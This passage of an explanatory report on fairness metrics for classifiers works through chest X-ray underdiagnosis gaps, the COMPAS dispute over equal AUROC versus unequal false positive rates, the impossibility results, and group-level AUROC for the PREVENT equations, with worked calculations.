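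If a model read the images correctly but the test labels called some ill Black patients healthy, the model would appear to overdiagnose Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the opposite, so this kind of error in the test labels cannot explain the gap. Wrong labels in the training data still could, by teaching the model to give Black patients higher "no finding" scores. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warned that their labels might contain such a bias and that the models might amplify it. A real difference in age or prevalence would also raise the scores, so error rates alone are not enough to identify the cause.

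### Two points on one curve

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, trained the same type of network on CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. For each label they set one threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.20 over all patients, and then compared groups. The published version, *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), gives these results for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR:

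| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Sensitivity (healthy patients cleared) | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Underdiagnosis rate (ill patients cleared) | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Youden's J | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, resampled test set | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity, resampled test set | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Underdiagnosis rate, resampled test set | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

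The model labeled 25% of ill Black patients and 19% of ill white patients as healthy, although both groups had an AUROC of 0.85 and the same Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). Glocker and colleagues concluded that the model mostly performed differently across groups rather than worse for some of them. The normal model from the previous section supports the view that the two groups share a ROC curve, although equal values of J do not prove it. Under that model, lowering the threshold for white patients until their underdiagnosis rate reached 25% would raise their sensitivity to about 0.81, close to the 0.80 for Black patients.

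A difference in prevalence could produce a shift of this size. In the test set, 36% of Black patients' images and 29% of white patients' had the label "no finding". The log-odds of being healthy therefore differ by

ln(0.36/0.64) − ln(0.29/0.71) = 0.32.

Under the normal model, white patients' error rates imply that the mean scores of healthy and ill patients are 1.55 standard deviations apart. If the scores are calibrated, their log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.55 among healthy patients and among ill ones. The difference in prevalence shifts the log-odds by 0.32, or 0.32/1.55 = 0.21 standard deviations. This raises the underdiagnosis rate from Φ(−0.88) = 0.19 to Φ(−0.88 + 0.21) = 0.25, the rate for Black patients in the table.

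Glocker and colleagues then resampled the test images to balance age and prevalence across racial groups. The gap in underdiagnosis between Black and white patients fell from 0.06 to 0.01 in MIMIC-CXR and from 0.03 to zero in CheXpert. A change in prevalence alone cannot alter a false positive rate, so balancing age probably caused most of the reduction. Black patients in the MIMIC-CXR test set were about five years younger than white patients on average, and younger patients tend to get higher "no finding" scores. Age is thus a confounder. A second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine* (2022), is about this kind of factor.

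Researchers dispute whether this excuses the model. A hospital's patients are not balanced by age, so with the same threshold for everyone, the model would still wrongly label more of the ill Black patients as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even if prevalence is not. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm to patients may be the same whatever causes the disparity, but point out that the remedy depends on the cause.

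The gap remained for pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. A positive case for this label is an ill patient, so low sensitivity means missed disease. In MIMIC-CXR, the model detected 79% of effusions in Black patients and 84% in white patients, although its AUROC was higher for Black patients (0.91 against 0.89). Resampling barely changed the two sensitivities. Glocker and colleagues concluded that the models were worse at detecting effusions in Black patients. The resampled CheXpert results support this, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for white patients. But in MIMIC-CXR, Black patients also had fewer false alarms, so a shift in scores explains the gap better there.

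In another experiment, Glocker and colleagues trained the MIMIC-CXR network to predict race and sex as well as disease. Its sensitivity for effusions became 74% in Black patients and 86% in white patients, so the gap grew from 5 to 12 percentage points. The AUROCs stayed at 0.91 and 0.89.

### Separate thresholds for each group

If two groups share a ROC curve, separate thresholds can give them the same sensitivity and specificity. For "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR, raising Black patients' threshold by about a fifth of a standard deviation would lower their underdiagnosis rate from 0.25 to 0.19. If scores are normally distributed, their sensitivity for "no finding" would fall from 0.80 to 0.74. Fewer ill patients would be cleared, but more healthy ones would be sent for further examination. In the earlier example, lowering group B's threshold by 0.5 made both of its error rates exactly equal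 to group A's. Adding 0.5 to each of group B's scores would have had the same effect.

Recalibrating the scores works only if it removes the shift in this way. Matching each group's scores to its observed frequencies does not equalize the error rates when prevalence differs. The calculation for MIMIC-CXR assumed calibrated scores in both groups and still gave underdiagnosis rates of 0.19 and 0.25.

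If the groups' ROC curves differ, separate thresholds can equalize both error rates only where the curves cross, and the error rates there may not suit the clinical task, as with groups A and C in the background example. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) explains that if the curves meet only at their ends, equalizing both rates without randomized decisions requires flagging everyone or no one.

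Suppose group D's negatives have scores distributed as N(0,1), like group A's, but its positives have scores distributed as N(1,1) instead of N(1.5,1). Group D's ROC curve then lies below group A's everywhere except at the ends. At a false positive rate of 0.20, the model detects 74% of group A's positives and 56% of group D's. Equalized odds at that false positive rate would require group A's sensitivity to fall to 56%, but no single threshold gives group A both rates.

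Hardt and colleagues equalize false positive rates and sensitivities across groups by mixing two thresholds at random. Their method flags everyone above the higher threshold, no one below the lower one, and people in between with a fixed probability. The resulting rates lie on the straight line between two points of the group's ROC curve, so a group can reach points below its curve. For group A, raising the threshold to 1.53 and flagging 15% of the remaining people at random would give a false positive rate of 0.20 and a sensitivity of 0.56, the same as group D's. Group D would gain nothing, and the model would miss about 180 more of every 1,000 positives in group A. Two people in group A with the same score could also get different decisions.

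The full method considers every combination of error rates that all groups can reach and picks the one that minimizes

false positive rate × cost of a false alarm + (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss.

No group can do better than the lowest curve allows. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a developer who wants better results has to improve the model for the group it serves worst. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that making a diagnostic model worse for one group is ethically desirable. They expect AUROCs to differ between some groups because disease can be harder to detect at some ages.

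A weaker requirement, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity, avoids the coin toss because it requires only equal sensitivity. Lowering group D's threshold to 0.34 would raise its sensitivity to 0.74, the same as group A's, but its false positive rate would be 0.37 instead of 0.20. Hospitals could similarly adjust thresholds to equalize only underdiagnosis rates, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that large gaps in overdiagnosis could remain.

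### Practical and legal limits

A hospital can use group-specific thresholds only if it knows each patient's group when the model makes its prediction. About 100,000 MIMIC-CXR images have no data on race or insurance, because the hospital recorded this information only for patients admitted to intensive care. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues add that people do not always report their race consistently and that racial categories have unclear boundaries.

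Each added attribute also multiplies the number of thresholds. The 2021 study used two sexes, five age bands, six racial or ethnic categories and three types of insurance, which make 180 combinations. Many would contain too few patients to set a threshold reliably. Native American patients, for example, account for 0.29% of the MIMIC-CXR images with known race.

Thresholds that work in one hospital may fail in another. A correction based on MIMIC-CXR would make the model less likely to label women healthy, but in ChestX-ray14 men had the higher underdiagnosis rate, so the same correction could widen the gap there. Thresholds can also depend on the setting within a hospital. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* derives separate thresholds for outpatients and inpatients by weighing sensitivity against the number of alerts.

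Some laws forbid group-specific thresholds. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The ban does not cover diagnosis, but Glocker and colleagues say that medical developers also need to consider ethical limits and regulation before they build group membership into a model. They note that fair predictions may sometimes require using group membership.

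### AUROC gaps and underdiagnosis gaps since 2025

Better training data might narrow the gaps without separate thresholds. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models with Finely-Controllable Synthetic*, built a generator that produces synthetic chest X-rays for a given disease, age, sex and race. They trained one classifier on about 66,000 real MIMIC-CXR images, and another on 565,000 synthetic images and then the same real ones. For each classifier, they calculated the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups in AUROC and in underdiagnosis rate. The table shows each gap without and with the synthetic images.

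| Test data and groups | AUROC gap | Underdiagnosis gap |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and race | 0.149 → 0.149 | 0.260 → 0.210 |
| CheXpert, sex and race | 0.051 → 0.038 | 0.123 → 0.099 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex and age | 0.110 → 0.104 | 0.614 → 0.519 |
| CheXpert, sex and age | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.434 → 0.346 |
| ChestX-ray14, sex and age | 0.210 → 0.168 | 0.349 → 0.269 |
| PadChest (Spain), sex and age | 0.295 → 0.315 | 0.603 → 0.490 |

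The underdiagnosis gap narrowed in all six comparisons, but the AUROC gap did not change for sex and race in MIMIC-CXR and grew slightly in PadChest. An auditor who tracked only AUROC would have seen no progress in these comparisons. The evidence of improvement is stronger in PadChest, where the 95% confidence intervals for the two underdiagnosis gaps, 0.580 to 0.626 and 0.460 to 0.521, do not overlap. In MIMIC-CXR, the intervals for sex and race overlap, so chance may account for some of the improvement.

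The two columns measure different tasks, because Moroianu and colleagues averaged AUROC over all the labels, while underdiagnosis concerns only "no finding". An underdiagnosis gap can also narrow because a model predicts "no finding" for fewer patients in every group. A model that never predicted "no finding" would have a gap of zero. A fairer comparison would use the AUROC for "no finding" alone and hold the overall underdiagnosis rate constant.

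A model with a high overall AUROC can still miss disease much more often in some groups than in others. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested CheXzero, a model that learned from X-rays and their written reports without separate disease labels. On 666 CheXpert test images, its AUROCs for three conditions were between 0.917 and 0.938, comparable to or better than radiologists' performance. But rates of missed disease differed more between groups for the model than for three radiologists who read the same images. The test set's labels came from radiologists, so errors by automatic labelling software cannot explain the result, though differences in age or prevalence still could. For 45 of 48 findings in PadChest, the model's miss rate differed by more than 20 percentage points between patients aged 18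 to 40 and those over 80.

These studies chose their thresholds differently, which makes their gaps hard to compare. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues maximized F1, and Glocker and colleagues fixed the overall false positive rate. Yang and colleagues maximized Youden's J on validation data, as did *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026). The 2026 paper calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole patients instead of single images, which avoids the problem of repeated images in the CheXpert Plus audit.

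*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared* (2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 117 chest X-ray models built on nine public image encoders. Within one hospital, false positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly between racial groups, but AUROC did not differ significantly in any model. Between women and men, false positive rates differed significantly in four of five datasets and AUROC in one. In most models, racial groups with a lower false positive rate also had lower sensitivity, as would happen if scores were shifted between groups. Another 299 models gave the same results. The paper concludes that auditors who find a gap by race or sex should examine the threshold for each group and hospital before they examine the model.

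That advice may not apply to age, where the gaps are often largest. In the CheXpert Plus audit, a shift in scores could not fully explain the gap between age groups, so separate thresholds alone might not close it.

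## COMPAS: equal AUROC, unequal false positive rates

In 2016 the same combination of equal AUROCs and unequal error rates set off a public dispute about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), bases the scores partly on a questionnaire that most defendants answer when they enter jail. Scores run from 1 to 10, and COMPAS labels 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high".

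ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the COMPAS scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters matched them to court and jail records. The reporters counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court hearing. They treated both "medium" and "high" scores as predictions of recidivism, because Northpointe's guide for practitioners says that both draw more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do. In this report's terms, the threshold is 5 and a positive case is a person with a new arrest.

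The counts below are ProPublica's, and the rates follow from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest (TP) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest (FP) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest (FN) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest (TN) | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.59 |
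| Accuracy | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Prevalence | 0.51 | 0.39 |

Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among people with a new arrest, it rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. Both differences favor white defendants, since a flag can keep someone in jail before trial. With the threshold raised to 8, ProPublica still found false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

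Accuracy shows little of this disparity because the extra false alarms for Black defendants are nearly offset by fewer misses. F1 is higher for Black defendants because it rises with sensitivity and ignores true negatives, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that COMPAS worked better for them.

### Northpointe's answer

Three Northpointe researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied that July with two main arguments. The first was that COMPAS had "accuracy equity", their term for equal AUROCs. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) reports an AUROC of about 0.69 for both Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data. ProPublica had already published concordance scores of 62.3% for Black defendants and 62.5% for white ones. Concordance is related to AUROC but also takes into account how soon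 people are arrested.

Northpointe's second argument was predictive parity, which means equal precision. A medium or high score was followed by a new arrest for 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance (z = 1.96). The gap is wider for low scores, which were followed by a new arrest for 35% of Black defendants and 29% of white ones (z = 3.7).

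Other critics of ProPublica looked at calibration. COMPAS scores are ranks from 1 to 10, not probabilities, so calibration here means that people with the same score are equally likely to be rearrested in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that this was approximately true, and that precision was similar at thresholds of 5 and above. A recent paper, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, relies on her finding and gives each COMPAS score a single arrest rate for both groups.

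Precision is useful to a judge because it measures how likely a person with this label is to be arrested again. The false positive rate matters more to a defendant who will not be arrested again, because it measures the chance that such a person gets the label anyway. ProPublica argued in its response to Northpointe that the results look very different from the perspective of people wrongly classified as future criminals. COMPAS had flagged 59% of all Black defendants, compared with 35% of white defendants.

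### How both sides' figures can be true

Equal AUROCs do not refute ProPublica's charge, because shifting all of one group's scores by the same amount leaves its AUROC unchanged. The error rates suggest that roughly such a shift occurred. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, as in the X-ray calculations, the rates in the table imply AUROCs of 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.71 for white defendants. They also imply that Black defendants score 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations higher than white defendants with the same outcome.

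The difference in prevalence is large enough to produce such a shift even if the scores predict arrests equally well for both groups. The log-odds of a new arrest differ by 0.49 between the groups, and under this model, calibrated scores would differ by about 0.65 standard deviations as a result.

Equal precision is a stronger constraint than equal AUROC because it ties the error rates to prevalence. For a group of n people, p is the prevalence and PPV is the precision.

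1. The group has pn positives, so the number of true positives is TP = sensitivity × pn.
2. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.
3. The group has (1 − p)n negatives, and the false positive rate (FPR) is FP divided by that number.

Putting these together gives the formula in Chouldechova:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity.

The formula reproduces ProPublica's rates exactly:

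| | p / (1 − p) | (1 − PPV) / PPV | Sensitivity | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 1.059 | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.448 |
| White defendants | 0.649 | 0.691 | 0.523 | 0.235 |
| Ratio | 1.63 | 0.85 | 1.38 | 1.91 |

The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Higher prevalence contributes a factor of 1.63 and higher sensitivity a factor of 1.38, while slightly higher precision lowers the ratio. If both groups had a precision of 0.60 and a sensitivity of 0.60, the false positive rates would still be 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants.

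### The impossibility results

Chouldechova concluded more generally that if two groups differ in prevalence and a classifier has the same precision in both, its false positive rate and sensitivity cannot both match across the groups. The only exceptions are a precision of exactly 1, which means no false positives, or a sensitivity of zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that needs no threshold. They considered three conditions on scores that are meant as probabilities:

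- **Calibration within groups:** in each group, a fraction s of the people who score s are positive.
- **Balance for the positive class:** positives have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the negative class:** negatives have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal prevalence or the scores predict every outcome perfectly. A short calculation shows why. Suppose positives average x and negatives average y in both groups. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its prevalence, so

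p = px + (1 − p)y, which rearranges to p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y.

If x is less than 1, then p / (1 − p) = y / (1 − x). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their prevalence must be the same too. If x = 1, then y = 0, and prediction is perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the three conditions even approximately requires something close to equal prevalence or perfect prediction.

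Neither theorem involves AUROC. A tool can have equal AUROCs and equal error rates across groups with different prevalence, as long as its precision can differ between them. The theorems also do not determine how large a gap must be or which measure a court should equalize. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly declined to recommend one.

Suppose a county using COMPAS wanted Black defendants' false positive rate to be 0.23, the rate for white defendants, while keeping precision at the white defendants' level of 0.59. The formula then gives a sensitivity of 0.32, so the tool would miss about two-thirds of Black defendants who go on to be arrested. Chouldechova prefers, at least in some cases, to let precision differ. Under the normal model, raising the threshold for Black defendants until their false positive rate was 0.23 would give a sensitivity of about 0.50, close to the 0.52 for white defendants.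 Precision would then be 0.69 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white ones, so flagged Black defendants would be more likely to be arrested than flagged white defendants.

A better model could reduce the conflict but not remove it. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that reducing false positives need not mean more false negatives. This can be true if developers find a model with a higher ROC curve, but not if they only move the threshold along the same curve. For Black defendants, lowering the false positive rate to 0.23 while keeping sensitivity at 0.72 would require precision to rise from 0.63 to 0.76.

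Researchers still disagree about whether the error-rate gap is bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that ProPublica and Northpointe were both right, because they measured different things. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* quotes the legal scholar Megan Stevenson, who does not count unequal false positive rates as racial bias and writes that most other researchers don't either. One reason is that even an accurate model has unequal error rates when the distribution of risk differs between groups.

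Chouldechova considered a simple policy in which flagged people get a longer sentence than everyone else. Among people who are not arrested again, the racial gap in average sentence is the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a flag added 12 months, Black defendants would serve an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants among people with no new arrest, and 2.4 months more among people with a new arrest. These figures assume that a flag leads to punishment. If it led to drug treatment or job training, the group with more flags would receive more help.

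Differences in criminal record do not fully explain the gap in false positives. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offenses and seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high.

### Comparing people across groups

Kallus and Zhou's cross-group AUROC is the probability that a random positive from one group scores higher than a random negative from the other. It has two values, depending on which group the positive comes from. The gap between them shows whether one group's scores are higher overall, which the within-group AUROC does not show.

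Kallus and Zhou wanted scores with more than ten levels for their COMPAS audit, so instead of using Northpointe's, they trained their own logistic regression on ProPublica's data about 6,167 defendants and tested it on the 30% they had held out. They treated *not* reoffending as the positive outcome, so a high score means that someone is predicted to be unlikely to reoffend. The paper calls the other outcome "violent" recidivism, but the sample size suggests that it was recidivism of any kind, because ProPublica had 6,172 people in its main analysis and only 4,020 in its analysis of violent crime.

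| Comparison | Chance that the person who did not reoffend gets the safer score |
|---|---|
| Black non-reoffender and Black reoffender | 0.737 |
| White non-reoffender and white reoffender | 0.701 |
| Black non-reoffender and white reoffender | 0.604 |
| White non-reoffender and Black reoffender | 0.813 |

The model's within-group AUROC is 0.036 higher for Black defendants, a difference small enough to be chance. The cross-group gap is 0.209, which is far too large to be chance given standard errors of about 0.02 on each value. A Black defendant who did not reoffend had only a 60% chance of ranking as safer than a white defendant who did. A second model, which Kallus and Zhou trained specifically for ranking, gave nearly the same cross-group values (0.599 and 0.827), so the choice of logistic regression does not explain the gap.

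They also compared each group's members with people of both races. White reoffenders gained the most, ranking as safer than a random non-reoffender about 36% of the time, compared with 23% for Black reoffenders. Black non-reoffenders ranked as riskier than a random reoffender 30% of the time, compared with 22% for white non-reoffenders.

Kallus and Zhou almost closed the gap by applying an increasing function to Black defendants' scores, which brought the two cross-group values to 0.724 and 0.716 and left the within-group AUROC unchanged. The AUROC for all defendants together fell from 0.743 to 0.730. They did this to illustrate how much distortion equality would require, and did not recommend it.

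Their caveat matters here because the cross-group values give equal weight to a random non-reoffender from each group, although the groups reoffend at different rates. Calling the gap unfair assumes that these two people should face the same risk of being ranked wrongly. Someone who wants a score to reflect each person's probability of arrest would expect a gap, because the group with higher prevalence gets higher risk scores. In the earlier example, groups A and B had equal prevalence, so the cross-group gap revealed a calibration error. The model in this audit had a large gap even though it was well calibrated within each race.

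### A new arrest is not the same as a new crime

The analysis so far treats the recorded outcomes as correct, but ProPublica's data contain at least one clear mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but wrongly kept 998 who had one. Removing those 998 people lowers prevalence among all defendants from 45.1% to 36.2%. It hardly affects the false positive rate or sensitivity, but it lowers precision. If the correction removed the same share of arrests from every group, precision would fall to about 0.54 for Black defendants and 0.50 for white defendants. The disagreement between ProPublica and Northpointe would remain, but a flag would be a weaker sign of a future arrest than either side's figures suggest.

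Courts want to know who will commit a crime, but the data record only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people without a new arrest may have reoffended. This distorts comparisons between groups if police catch one group more often, which Fogliato and colleagues consider likely for minor offenses. The evidence is strongest for drug crimes. Surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, but police arrest Black people for drug offenses more than twice as often. The limited research on violent crime suggests that differences in policing affect those arrests less.

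Fogliato and colleagues calculated how many undetected white reoffenders it would take to change the conclusions about COMPAS. To simplify the calculation, they assumed that nobody was arrested for a crime they did not commit and that every Black reoffender was caught, though they acknowledge that both assumptions are implausible. The second can be relaxed by counting only the undetected white reoffenders in excess of any undetected Black ones.

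If 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the AUROC for white defendants could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76, depending on the hidden reoffenders' scores. If 12% were, which would make reoffending equally common in both groups, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84. The bounds are wide because they include extreme cases in which the hidden reoffenders are exactly the people with the lowest or highest scores. ProPublica's counts are enough to work out two less extreme cases. In the first, hidden white reoffenders have the same range of scores as white defendants with a new arrest. In the second, their scores are like those of white defendants without one.

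| | Black, as recorded | White, as recorded | White, hidden reoffenders score like those with a new arrest | White, hidden reoffenders score like those without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Sensitivity | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Precision | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

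In both cases the AUROCs are no longer equal, and they differ in opposite directions. The error-rate gaps do not shrink, even though the groups now reoffend equally often. The gap in false positive rates grows from 0.21 to 0.29 in the first case, and the gap in sensitivity grows from 0.20 to 0.26 in the second. Predictive parity also fails, because a flagged white defendant would be more likely to reoffend than a flagged Black defendant. The flag would therefore overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones.

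Fogliato and colleagues proved that, in these data, hidden reoffending by white defendants cannot narrow both the false positive rate gap and the sensitivity gap with Black defendants. White defendants' true false positive rate is higher than the recorded one only if COMPAS flagged fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and their true sensitivity is higher only if it flagged more than 52%. At a hidden share of 12%, neither rate can equal that of Black defendants, however many of the hidden reoffenders COMPAS flagged. This undermines a common reading of the impossibility results, that the unequal error rates are a harmless by-product of unequal prevalence.

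Calibration is even more fragile. Black and white defendants with the same score do not differ significantly in recorded rearrest rates (p = 0.49). Fogliato and colleagues found that as few as 20 hidden white reoffenders would reverse that result if they all had a score of 8. That is a worst case, but 30 were enough when they spread the hidden reoffenders over several scores. We therefore cannot tell from arrest data whether COMPAS is calibrated for actual crime unless we also have some outside evidence about who gets caught.

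Policing can distort the inputs to a score as well as the outcomes. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, models a tool that counts risk factors such as past arrests and flags people who have enough of them. In the model, two groups commit violent crimes at the same rate of 3%, but police watch one more closely. As a result, among people who will not reoffend, each risk factor appears in 35% of that group and 15% of the other. With ten factors and the same sensitivity in both groups, the heavily policed group has a false positive rate of 14.8% and a precision of 11%, compared with 1.1% and 64% in the other group.

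In the COMPAS data, Pollanen finds false positive rates for violent crime of 14.2% for Black defendants, who have an average of 3.5 recorded risk factors, and 4.9% for white defendants, who have an average of 2.0. He presents this as an illustration, not as proof that policing caused the gap. The policing model also does not fit the main COMPAS results very well. It raises the scores only of people who will not reoffend, which would lower the AUROC of the heavily policed group. But the recorded AUROCs are equal, and Black defendants with a new arrest also score higher than white defendants with one. If heavier policing instead added risk factors to the records of everyone in a group, it would produce a score shift. A calibration check would normally reveal this shift, but may not if the same policing also leads to more new arrests.

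## PREVENT: similar ranking within groups, different ranking across them

Kallus and Zhou used four AUROCs to compare two groups, two within groups and two across them. Comparing k groups this way takes k² AUROCs, so five groups would need 25. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a single value per group and try it on PREVENT.

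PREVENT (Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events) is a set of equations from the American Heart Association that estimate the 10-year and 30-year risk of heart failure and of atherosclerotic disease, in which fatty deposits narrow the arteries. *Cardiovascular Risk Assessment and Lipid-Lowering Therapy Recommendations in Primary Prevention* describes the equations as meant for people aged 30 to 79 without cardiovascular disease and derived from the data of 3.3 million Americans. The inputs include age, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function, diabetes and smoking. Men and women have separate equations, and race is not an input.

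Wang and colleagues applied the published 10-year equation for atherosclerotic disease to American health records. Their test set has 166,088 people, followed for an average of 7.1 years. The positive cases are the 2,934 people (1.8%) who developed the disease.

| | Within-group AUROC | Group-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 |
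| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Non-Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 |

The within-group AUROCs differ by at most 0.013 between these racial groups and by 0.004 between the ethnic groups. The group-level AUROCs differ by 0.080 and 0.075. For a group m, the group-level AUROC is

P(S⁺ > S⁻ | at least one of the two people belongs to m).

It therefore includes pairs of a group member and someone outside the group. Wang and colleagues argue that these pairs matter because clinics usually apply the same treatment rules to everyone, so a patient's risk is high or low relative to the whole population.

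### The pairs behind an overall AUROC

To see how the different AUROCs fit together, draw a random positive and a random negative from the whole population. The positive comes from group g with a probability equal to that group's share of all positives, r⁺(g). The negative comes from group h with probability r⁻(h), that group's share of all negatives. The two draws are independent, so

AUROC = Σ_g Σ_h r⁺(g) · r⁻(h) · AUROC(g, h),

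where AUROC(g, h) takes its positives from g and its negatives from h, so it is a within-group AUROC if g = h and a cross-group AUROC otherwise. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, credit this decomposition to Kallus and Zhou and write the weights in terms of group size and prevalence. If group g makes up a fraction q of the population and has prevalence π, and overall prevalence is p, then

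r⁺(g) = qπ / p and r⁻(g) = q(1 − π) / (1 − p).

Groups A and B from the first section, for example, both have a within-group AUROC of 0.856, and B's scores are 0.5 lower. The table shows the weight of each kind of pair for two groups of equal size at three combinations of prevalence.

| Positive from | Negative from | AUROC | Both 20% | A 40%, B 10% | A 10%, B 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.856 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
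| B | B | 0.856 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| A | B | 0.921 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| B | A | 0.760 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| **Overall AUROC** | | | **0.848** | **0.880** | **0.815** |

The same pair of subgroup AUROCs is compatible with all three overall values, none of which equals 0.856. When the higher-scoring group also has more positives, most cross-group pairs are easy to rank correctly, so the overall AUROC rises above that of either group. Kallus and Zhou's COMPAS model, for example, had a slightly higher AUROC for all defendants together than for either race.

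Movahhedrad and colleagues construct a more extreme case with three equally large groups, each with a prevalence of 50%. One score ranks every positive above every negative within each group, but it also ranks everyone in the third group above everyone in the second, and everyone in the second above everyone in the first. Its AUROC is 1 in each group but 0.67 overall. A second score has an AUROC of only 0.71 in each group, but it does not depend on the group, so its overall AUROC is also 0.71, higher than the first score's. Testing the groups two at a time would not have revealed this reversal, because the first score has an AUROC of at least 0.75 in any mix of two groups.

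Such reversals also occur in real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 measures of how uncertain a language model is about its answers, using four sets of questions as the groups. In 66 of the 595 possible pairs of measures, one measure had the higher AUROC in every set but the lower AUROC in some mixture of the sets. All 66 reversals disappeared after they gave each measure a similar distribution of scores in every set.

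### Which measures can be rebuilt from group values

Here, a measure is collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of the group values. Movahhedrad and colleagues cite *Collapsibility of performance metrics in clinical predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) as a recent study of AUROC's failure to meet this condition. We can tell from their formulas whether the common threshold-dependent measures meet it.

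| Measure | Can group values rebuild it? | Weight of each group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Its share of all people |
| Sensitivity | Yes | Its share of positives |
| Specificity | Yes | Its share of negatives |
| Precision | Yes | Its share of flagged people |
| F1 | Yes | Its share of flagged people and positives, added together |
| AUROC | No | Cross-group pairs are missing |

The entry for F1 holds even though F1 is a harmonic mean, because its denominator, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of people flagged plus the number of positives, and both can be added up over groups. The weights for precision and F1 depend on whom the model flags, so they change with the threshold.

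Overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the group sensitivities, so it always lies between the lowest and highest of them. If it is 0.60, at least one group has a sensitivity of 0.60 or less. Overall AUROC can fall outside the range of the group values. An overall AUROC of 0.85 could come from groups that all have 0.80 or groups that all have 0.90.

### Identity words in comment moderation

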